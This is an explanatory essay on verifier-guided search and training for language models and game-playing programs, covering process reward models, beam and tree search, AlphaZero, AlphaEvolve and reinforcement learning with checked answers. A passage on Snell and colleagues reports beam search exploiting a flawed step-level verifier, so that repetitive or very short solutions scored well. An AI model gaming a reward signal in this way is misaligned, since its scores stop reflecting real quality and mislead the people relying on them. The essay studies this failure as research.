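Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition under which training on a verifier's scores should make a model better. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Let g* be the direction that would improve the model's true performance fastest. The loop can't observe g*, so it takes a step in an estimated direction ĝ, based on the answers it generated and the scores they received:

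ĝ = ρ × g* + ξ_G + ξ_V + b

ρ measures how well the verifier's scores line up with true quality. ξ_G is random noise from generating a limited number of answers, and ξ_V is random noise from the verifier's errors. The last term, b, is bias, an error in the same direction every time.

Let η be the size of the step, L a limit on how sharply the slope of performance can change, and σ_G² and σ_V² the average squared sizes of the two kinds of noise. Chojecki's *variance inequality* states that performance should improve on average if

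ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2) × (ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

The left side of the inequality is the useful part of the step, and the right side is the possible damage from overshooting, which grows with the step size and the noise. Chojecki derives the inequality by approximating the change in performance as a gain proportional to η minus a loss proportional to η², averaging over the noise, and dividing by η.

The result assumes that performance varies smoothly with the parameters and that the step is small. It also assumes that both kinds of noise average to zero and are uncorrelated with g* and with each other, and that the bias b is negligible. Under these assumptions, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still improve.

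Chojecki applies the inequality to a model that checks its own answers. The verifier is then about as noisy as the generator. He argues that the condition will rarely hold at realistic step sizes unless the noise is low, and recommends improving the verifier, for example by running code or combining several judges.

But noise alone doesn't prevent improvement, because a small enough step always satisfies the inequality if ρ is positive. For example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and each kind of noise is ten times as large as ‖g*‖². Dividing both sides by ‖g*‖² leaves 0.5 on the left. The right side is about 1.01 when ηL is 0.1, so the condition fails, but it falls to about 0.41 when ηL is 0.04, and the condition holds. Noise makes training slower and require more compute, but smaller steps and more samples can compensate for it.

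Shared errors are a more serious problem because they break the assumptions. If a model approves its own mistakes, its errors in generating and checking are not independent. A misconception also pushes training in the same wrong direction every time, so it belongs in b, which the inequality leaves out. If b points away from g* strongly enough to outweigh the useful part of the update, training will on average make the model worse, however small the steps. Drawing more samples only estimates the wrong direction more precisely. A verifier that makes different mistakes can reduce this bias, which may be why models gain more from verifiers from other model families than from checking themselves.

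## What does checking unfinished work add?

A loop that can check only finished answers throws away a whole attempt for a single mistake. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the predictor gets each one right with probability 0.8, and one wrong step ruins the result. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. Even with a perfect check at the end, the loop needs about 87 attempts on average, or roughly 1,700 steps.

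A *step-level verifier* judges unfinished work, such as one line of a proof or one position in a game. If a perfect one checks every step and the loop redoes only the steps that fail, each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, and the task takes 25 steps. For n steps that each succeed with probability p, the expected number of steps is

- n / pⁿ with a check only at the end
- n / p with a check after every step

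The expected number of attempted steps grows exponentially with the length of the task if only the final result is checked, but only in proportion to the length if each step is checked. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a 100-step task would take an average of almost 500 billion attempted steps with a final check and 125 with step checks.

Checking each step also avoids the limit on best-of-N, which can add at most log₂ N bits of selection. Choosing between two candidates at each of 20 steps can add up to one bit per step, or 20 bits from 40 calls to the predictor. Best-of-N would need about a million finished answers to add as much.

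*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which the predictor writes a string of D random zeros and ones and only the string of all zeros is correct. On average, a loop that checks only the finished string needs D × 2ᴰ calls to the predictor, while a loop with a perfect step-level verifier needs 2D. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

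Here, a "perfect" verifier accepts an unfinished answer exactly when some continuation would make it a valid solution. For 3-SAT, this means deciding whether a puzzle with some variables already set can still be solved by setting the rest. Anyone who could do that quickly could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly by setting one variable at a time. So if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no fast and perfect step-level verifier, even though it is easy to check an answer once every variable is set.

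### How step errors accumulate

Suppose the predictor still gets each step right with probability 0.8, and the step-level verifier accepts 90% of right steps and some share of wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability q that an accepted step is right, just as it does for whole answers, and n accepted steps are all right with probability qⁿ:

| Wrong steps that pass | Accepted steps that are right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
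|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 99.4% | 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 58% | 6% |
| 30% | 92.3% | 20% | 0.03% |

A verifier that is good enough for a short task can therefore be nearly useless for a long one. But a reliable final check makes up for much of this, because the loop can start again when the finished answer fails. With a 10% false-pass rate, one run of the 20-step task takes about 27 steps and succeeds 58% of the time, so a success takes about 47 steps on average, still far below 1,700.

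This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies scores with systematic errors. In one example, the score overrates one option by a small fraction ε at every step, and the distortion grows at least in proportion to ε√n until it is large. In another, the scores are accurate but arrive one step late. A loop that uses them to choose the next step gains nothing, because the score doesn't depend on the step being considered.

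Late scores can still show that the previous step was a mistake, which helps if the loop can undo it. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that sometimes erases steps instead of adding them, and proved that for a broad class of verifier errors its accuracy doesn't fall as outputs get longer. Botta and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which a code model wrote test cases for Python functions and erased its last few tokens when a trained verifier rejected the output so far. This improved accuracy and reduced the computation needed.

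### Beam search and tree search

*Beam search* keeps several unfinished answers at once and repeatedly drops the worst:

```
function beam_search(problem, keep, branch):
    beams = [problem]
    repeat until every beam is a finished answer:
        candidates = every beam, extended by `branch` different next steps
        beams = the `keep` candidates that the verifier scores highest
    return the finished answer with the highest score
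```

If the loop keeps four beams and tries four continuations of each, it scores 16 candidates at every step. A more general *tree search* can also return to a branch it left earlier. For example, a depth-first search follows the most promising branch until the verifier scores it too low to continue, then backs up to the last choice and tries another branch.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player might compute 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several operations and judged whether reaching 24 from the remaining numbers was certain, possible or impossible, and the program kept the five best partial solutions.

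On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its steps in a single attempt. The search solved 74%, or 45% when it kept only one candidate per step. Without the search, GPT-4 solved 49% when it made a hundred complete attempts per game, with a perfect check at the end. Around 60% of the attempts made without the search could no longer succeed after the first operation, but a final check can detect this only once the attempt is over.

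GPT-4 was both generator and verifier here, so self-checking can work when the pieces are small enough. Seeing that 1, 2 and 3 can't make 24 is much easier than judging a page of reasoning. The game also has only three steps, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

### Training a verifier to judge steps

For most tasks, researchers have to train the step-level verifier, usually called a *process reward model*. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in math solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They trained one verifier on these judgments and another only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Then they had each verifier choose among many finished solutions to the same problem.

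The step-level verifier chose a correct answer on 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On questions from recent science and math exams, with 100 solutions per question, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer verifier and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. One likely reason is that some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a verifier trained on final answers learns to score them as correct. Uesato and colleagues earlier found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems.

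Lightman and colleagues' two verifiers both scored complete solutions. The experiment showed that step labels produce a better verifier, but it didn't test whether that verifier could guide a search.

Human labels are expensive, and they may not transfer from one model to another. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a verifier trained on the same 800,000 labels was easy to exploit when it judged a Google model's solutions instead of GPT-4's. They switched to automatic labels, made by a program that has the model complete an unfinished solution many times and counts how often the final answer is right. A verifier trained on these labels estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the steps so far are correct.

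Step-level verifiers now have a modest advantage over simple voting when the generator is capable. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares six of these verifiers on finished solutions to competition problems. Averaged over three generators and up to 64 samples, the best verifier reached 55.2% and voting reached 50.2%, while two verifiers did worse than voting. With 64 samples, the best verifier beat voting by 12.6 points for the weakest generator and by 0.8 points for the strongest.

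### When search beats plain resampling

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on competition math, using the same step-level verifier for both. Beam search was clearly better with a small budget. As the budget grew toward 256 samples, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind.

The result also depended on the difficulty of the question. Beam search was consistently better on medium and hard questions, because the model rarely found a full solution without guidance. On easy questions it got worse with more computation, which suggests that it was exploiting the verifier. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Neither method made much progress on the hardest questions. A variant of beam search that simulated a few steps ahead before scoring usually did worse than either method with the same amount of computation.

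*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured coverage instead, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. On grade-school problems, search with a step-level verifier beat resampling by more than 20 points when each produced one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the hardest competition problems, it trailed by 38 points at 32 solutions, even though it generated eight candidates for every path it kept.

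Yu and colleagues traced the failures of a version of search guided by a verifier's estimates of eventual success. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the verifier at some step discarded every candidate path that could have led to the right answer. Independent samples don't have this problem, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

The two studies' results on hard problems seem to conflict because they measured different things. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, best-of-N also had to rely on the flawed verifier to choose its answer. Yu and colleagues in effect gave both methods a perfect final check, which helps resampling more because its solutions are more varied. A loop with a proof checker or a good test suite is closer to Yu and colleagues' setup, so there is less reason to let an unreliable verifier discard unfinished work.

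Weak step scores have continued to limit searches. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7B Qwen math model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 reached 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search, the kind AlphaZero uses, reached 71.2%, though both generated far more text than best-of-8. Choosing perfectly among the eight samples would have given 79.8%. The verifier's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the answer's correctness near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores were least reliable early on, when a search could have saved the most work.

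How wide a search should be depends on how noisy the scores are. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider n candidates of which one is right. The right one deserves a score higher by Δ, and every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the wrong candidates then gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), by the bell-curve rule that also applies to best-of-N. This bonus outgrows the right candidate's advantage when n exceeds

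1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is less than 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A small improvement in the verifier can therefore allow a much wider search. The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that only one candidate is right, however many the loop draws.

Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. Beam search with a trained step-level verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when it kept four beams. When the score was instead the probability the model assigned to its own text, one model gained nothing and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. The experiment never kept more than four beams, so the results support the contrast between the two scores but don't show how wide the search can get before accuracy starts to fall.

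Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty also ranked beams by the model's own probabilities in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), which tested eight open models with up to 235 billion parameters. Wider beams did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. A predictor's probabilities measure how expected a step is, so a common mistake can rank highly.

Trained verifiers are also still unreliable. According to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026), they can be inaccurate on complex and unfamiliar tasks, and their scores can be systematically too high. Much current work tries to make the verifier output an estimate of its own uncertainty. For example, the method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses this estimate to decide when to stop and which unfinished solutions should get more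 samples.

### Partial credit for finished work

A loop can also build on partial progress by scoring complete but imperfect solutions. Suppose a program needs 20 separate improvements, and each proposal from the model has a 1% chance of containing any particular one. The chance that a single proposal contains all 20 is about 10⁻⁴⁰. If each improvement raises the score by itself, the loop can keep each one it finds and collect all 20 within about 2,000 proposals, even if it searches for them one at a time.

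Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the best-known system of this kind, a coding agent built on the Gemini models. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps that follow:

1. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into prompts.
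2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best programs that work correctly go into the database, where they can become the basis for further changes.

The search could get stuck if it always built on the single best program, so AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs. It can evolve separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

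DeepMind's results after a year include 30% fewer errors in detecting DNA variants, according to Digital Today. The software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make molecular simulation models about four times as fast.

People did part of the work, because a useful score is hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. The evolutionary search may matter less than it appears to. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), at least one simple method matched or beat a purpose-built evolution system in every setting, given the same budget. For mathematical bounds, changing the search space made more difference than changing the search method. These findings don't make the evaluator less important, since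 the simple methods also search for high scores.

### Language models search close to home

A graded score shows which attempts were better, but the generator still has to use that information well. In *Prior Knowledge or Search* (May 2026), Redko, Ivanova and colleagues tested this with problems where the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Three open models had 50 guesses to find the lowest point of a hidden mathematical function, given only the allowed range and the results of their earlier guesses.

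The researchers compared them with CMA-ES, a standard optimization method that draws guesses from a cloud of points and moves and reshapes the cloud as results come in. These are the average numbers of problems on which each did better:

| Type of problem | Language model | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with many low points | 82 | 18 |
| Physical systems with isolated low points | 40 | 60 |
| Standard test functions, two dimensions | 26 | 22 |
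| Standard test functions, five dimensions | 13 | 35 |

The models searched greedily, making small changes to the best guess so far. That works when good solutions are common, because one is usually nearby. On the physical systems, the models explored 22% of the available space on average, compared with 71% for CMA-ES, and often missed the isolated good solution. In a separate test, the researchers supplied ten random guesses and asked for more. The next proposal was always closest to the best of the ten, even when the models were told to use a more exploratory method.

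A scaffold can supply exploration that the predictor lacks. In one hybrid, CMA-ES ran the search and the language model could override its proposals. The hybrid beat the model alone by 67 to 33 on the physical systems but lost by 19 to 81 on the functions with many low points, where greedy search was an advantage. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) found better solutions to mathematical problems by combining a language model with basin-hopping, a classical method that repeatedly disturbs a good solution and then improves it again.

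Redko and colleagues also had models improve short programs for graphics chips over five rounds of feedback. On one group of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct programs rose from 35% to 56% in CUDA, a widely used language, but fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR, a much rarer one. The two versions of the task also differed in other ways, so the model's unfamiliarity with TVM IR may not fully explain the fall. Still, the fall shows that a loop can make its candidates worse even when the feedback is accurate. Keeping the best program from any round would prevent the loss but would not produce further gains.

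### When a promising step leads nowhere

A step can be correct without being useful, as when a true line of algebra brings a proof no closer to completion. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that ordinary reward models can overlook where an unfinished solution is heading. Estimating the chance of eventual success avoids this mistake, but a few trial completions can miss a small chance. If the model would finish correctly from some point 1% of the time, 16 trial completions will all fail about 85% of the time, and the point will look worthless. These estimates are therefore least informative about the rare successes that a large search is supposed to find.

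Graded scores can mislead in a similar way. A natural score for a 3-SAT puzzle is the number of conditions a setting meets. Random settings meet seven-eighths of them on average, and a setting that meets all but one may still have most of its variables wrong. If every small change to that setting lowers the score, a greedy loop stays where it is. The same happens when a program needs two changes that help only together.

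For many real tasks, nobody knows what a partial result is worth until the end. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a particular action by an agent was right, so this has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. A coding agent can collect thousands of outcomes in a day, but someone planning a ten-year research program or a political campaign gets very few, and conditions may have changed by the next attempt.

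A loop can sometimes create its own intermediate checks. *Rethinking Verifiability* (yegonkim) suggests that an agent could split a problem into parts that are easier to verify and search for a solution to each. Passing these checks is useful only if it helps the agent pass the final one. For example, every part of a program can pass its own tests, but the whole program can still fail if two parts make different assumptions about the data they exchange.

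## Why does search make AlphaZero stronger than its network?

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board when play stops wins. A game can last for hundreds of moves, but the rules score only the final position. DeepMind (2017) built a program, AlphaGo Zero, that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, starting from random play. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

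### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes any position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The move probabilities make the network a predictor in the same sense as a language model, and the value is a step-level verifier.

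The program could simply play the most probable move. Instead, it builds a tree of possible continuations by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three stages:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downward, always choosing the move with the highest Q + U.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
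3. Carry the network's value back up the tree, updating the average for every move along the way.

Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through a move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant. The total counts visits to all the moves available from that position. At first the bonus dominates, so the search favors moves the network rates as probable. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the simulations' results matter more. If a move with a probability of 10% keeps leading to better positions than one with 60%, it gets a growing share of the simulations. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

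The network learns from the games that the search plays against itself:

```
function learn_by_self_play(network, rules):
    repeat:
        game, record = new game, []
        until the game is over:
            search_probs = tree_search(game, network, 1600)
            add (position, search_probs) to record
            play a move drawn from search_probs
        winner = rules.score(game)
        for each position in record:
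            move the network's probabilities toward search_probs
            move the network's value toward the actual result
```

The last two lines reduce a loss that adds two kinds of error:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1 for the player to move. The sum runs over all moves a, where π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. The first term makes the value more accurate. The second is distillation, since it trains the network to suggest immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds still better moves for the network to learn.

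### What search adds

Silver and colleagues compared several programs on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days by then.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
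| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the same network. By the Elo formula, the version with search would be favored by more than 200,000 to one in a single game, although the formula is unreliable for such lopsided matches.

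The bottom two rows show how much distillation achieved. AlphaGo Fan searched using 176 graphics chips. AlphaGo Zero's network evaluates the board once, without searching ahead, yet its rating implies that it would win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves is a different goal from playing well, and only training on game results rewards good play.

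A good predictor also reduces how much searching a program has to do. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's strength rose faster than Stockfish's with extra thinking time.

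### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on board sizes from 3×3 to 9×9 in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search compute to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

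If that rate held for another system, training it with ten times as much compute would cut the compute it later needs for search by 14/15. The extra training would reduce total compute if the system would otherwise use more than about ten times its original training compute on search over its lifetime. A program that millions of people use is a good candidate for more training, while one that has to solve a single hard problem may do better with more search.

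Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that the two substitute for each other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position the program might meet.

He also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of games. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, which is the simplest form of best-of-N. Jones credits this comparison to Paul Christiano and says the match may be a coincidence. The pattern also has to stop at perfect play, which his best programs reached. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are all small games with exact rules.

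### What is the verifier?

A simple program can determine the winner of a finished game of Go exactly, but nobody can check a single move so easily. To prove that a move wins, you would need a good answer to every possible reply, then to every reply after that, and so on to the end of the game. As far as anyone knows, a winning move has no short proof like the variable assignment that shows a 3-SAT formula can be satisfied.

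Search helps in Go even though there is no easy check for each move, so a loop doesn't need one for each output. A simpler game shows why search can help. Players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose a beginner can look only one move ahead but remembers which positions are good.

- With one or two counters left, the beginner can finish the game, so these positions are wins.
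- With three left, every move leaves the opponent one or two, so three is a loss.
- With four or five left, the beginner can leave the opponent three, so these are wins.

By repeating this, the beginner can work out the right move for a pile of any size, even though the rules only determine the winner when the table is empty. Each round, the beginner looks one move ahead, uses a known result to evaluate an earlier position, and remembers the new result for the next round.

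Go has too many positions to store a value for each, so AlphaGo Zero's network estimates the values. Near the end of a game, simulations reach finished positions, and the rules determine the score. Earlier in the game, simulations usually stop long before the end and use the network's estimates. These estimates are useful because the network was trained to predict the results of millions of finished games. Looking ahead also helps because a position is often easier to judge several moves later, once a fight between two groups of stones has been settled.

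The step-level verifiers for mathematics stay fixed while a search exploits their mistakes, but the network's value estimate can improve. If AlphaGo Zero's network overrates some kind of position, the search will steer games toward it, the program will lose some of those games, and the next round of training should lower the estimate.

Comparing two players is also much easier than judging a move, since they can play each other. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero continuously updated a single network without this test, so the method doesn't depend on it.

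Go therefore counts against the claim that a loop needs an easy check for everything it produces. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that a loop needs a reliable check somewhere and a way to use the result to evaluate earlier decisions. In Go, that evaluation also depends on the rules, because they determine the exact position that follows any move. The program can simulate a disastrous move in its search tree without affecting the real game, but someone planning a merger has no such simulator.

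### Could the same method work without a game?

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which treats the program as a model for building safe AI. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. Christiano saw a different approach in AlphaGo Zero, which is to find an operation that improves a system's decisions, train the system to make the improved decisions directly, and repeat.

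In Christiano's scheme, a procedure calls a weak model many times to produce a better judgment than a single call would, for example by splitting a question into parts. The model is then trained to reach that judgment in one call. If the procedure makes the model more capable without changing what it is trying to do, repeating it could produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano granted that a tree search for some simple goal in the real world wouldn't have this property, but he hoped that letting a well-intentioned system "think longer" might have it.

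Christiano's description of AlphaGo Zero mistakenly includes "using a rollout to see who wins" in the amplification step. AlphaGo Fan used rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't, as Silver and colleagues state. Christiano's wording could also suggest that DeepMind trained the network first and added search afterward, whereas search chose the moves from the first random game onward. The rollout mistake affects the comparison because, without rollouts, a search in the middle of a game relies mostly on the network's own evaluations. Training on finished games keeps those evaluations accurate, and Christiano's scheme has no obvious counterpart to a finished game.

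In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader argued that tree search works because somebody eventually wins, which keeps the move predictor's judgments tied to real results. Someone agreed in reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than Christiano's general scheme and more likely to be stable. Another reader asked whether the model in that scheme is also grounded, since it must eventually answer without consulting more copies of itself. The answer was that a simulated game of Go has a true winner even if both sides play badly or at random. A model working through an open-ended question gets no such signal.

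A critic of Christiano's approach illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose a network plays Go somewhat better when it runs for more steps. We train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, run it for more steps from there, and repeat. If the original network wouldn't become a great player given unlimited steps, this procedure won't produce one either, because it never uses an outside result to check whether the moves are improving. By this argument, amplification can approach what the original system would conclude after thinking indefinitely, but can't go beyond it.

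Christiano accepted that limit but thinks it matters less for people than for the imaginary network, because he expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers to the questions they face. He and the critic therefore disagree about how far careful thought can go without an outside test. The models that stopped improving after two or three rounds of training on their own verdicts are consistent with the critic's view, although they were much less capable at reasoning than the people Christiano had in mind.

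### Training language models on checked answers

In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test suite can check a language model's answers, as the final score checks a Go program's play. The simplest way to use this check is *expert iteration*, which trains the model on its own answers that pass, then repeats the process with the improved model. This distills best-of-N in roughly the way AlphaGo Zero distills tree search.

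*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* also learns from the failures. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Besides o1, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the models that made this approach central. The usual algorithm, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward r with the group's average:

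advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

If all eight answers to a question fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the question, although it has the most to learn from hard questions. At a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight answers fail 99% of the time.

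### When does checking beat imitation?

Developers can also skip the check and train a model to imitate good solutions written by people or by a stronger model. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches mathematically in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. One learner sees n correct solutions from an expert. The other sees n of the model's own attempts, each labeled correct or incorrect. Both may then use up to H tokens to answer a new question, and they score one point for every token left when they reach the right answer, so faster correct answers score higher.

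Setlur and colleagues measure how far each learner falls short of the best expert whose behavior is reasonably close to the original model's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is

- at least H / √n for any imitation method, on the hardest problems of this kind
- at most H / n for a simple method that uses the labels

If the number of examples grows in proportion to the token budget H, the shortfall from imitation grows as √H, while the shortfall with labels stays constant. Quadrupling both the budget and the data therefore doubles the advantage of checking.

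The result requires the original model's correct solutions to vary a lot in token length, so that an imitator wastes effort copying long solutions as well as short ones. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing a solution that scores clearly above its own average, which is a form of coverage. Otherwise, there are no good solutions for the labels to identify.

Setlur and colleagues don't assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Their theorem depends on how many labels the learner receives, regardless of how hard they were to produce. Labels that each took a team of experts a week would satisfy it as well as labels from a test suite. The improvement comes from accurate labels, and easy checking makes this kind of training practical.

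They tested the theory on competition mathematics with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Full reinforcement learning took too much compute at large budgets, so they used best-of-N with a trained verifier. It matched the accuracy of imitation with about an eighth of the tokens. As the theory predicts, the advantage depended on how much correct solutions varied. Best-of-N was 4.7 points more accurate than imitation on problems where they varied most, but 2.1 points less accurate where they varied least.

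### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Training on checked answers clearly makes models succeed more often on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) started the dispute by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32B model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

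Some of the original models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The original model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

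Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave models up to 16,384 attempts per question. They studied ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. Two of the puzzles show how different the effects can be:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph coloring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
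| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On graph coloring, training achieved what would otherwise have taken a very large loop, without reducing coverage, but on leg counting it did reduce coverage. Across 3,404 questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the original never solved and failed on 175 that the original solved at least once. The losses outweighed the gains for every model in the study, though only slightly for the larger ones.

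Wu and colleagues also note that a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero. Training can therefore add an ability only by making an already possible answer likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. Whether the ability counts as "new" depends on the number of samples.

Studies from late 2026 still find the same pattern. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt success of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Less varied answers don't seem to fully explain such losses, since *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that making a trained model's sampling more random narrows the difference in coverage but doesn't remove it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who matched the performance of reinforcement learning by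 resampling from the original model without any training. Like Jones's exchange rate in Hex, their result suggests that training can provide in advance what would otherwise take extra computation at the time of use.

Other experiments found that training did expand the range of problems a model could solve. In *KARL* (2026), an agent did better with two attempts after training than the original model did with 16. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the question, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed hundreds to catch up. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on the order of training. When a model had already studied written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent. When the researchers applied it directly to a partly trained model, coverage with 32 attempts rose too.

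A small amount of outside help can also make a large difference. In each of three rounds of training, Cai and colleagues showed their models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems that the models rarely or never solved, then continued with reinforcement learning. Coverage with 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied the new methods, and the checked rewards made them reliable.

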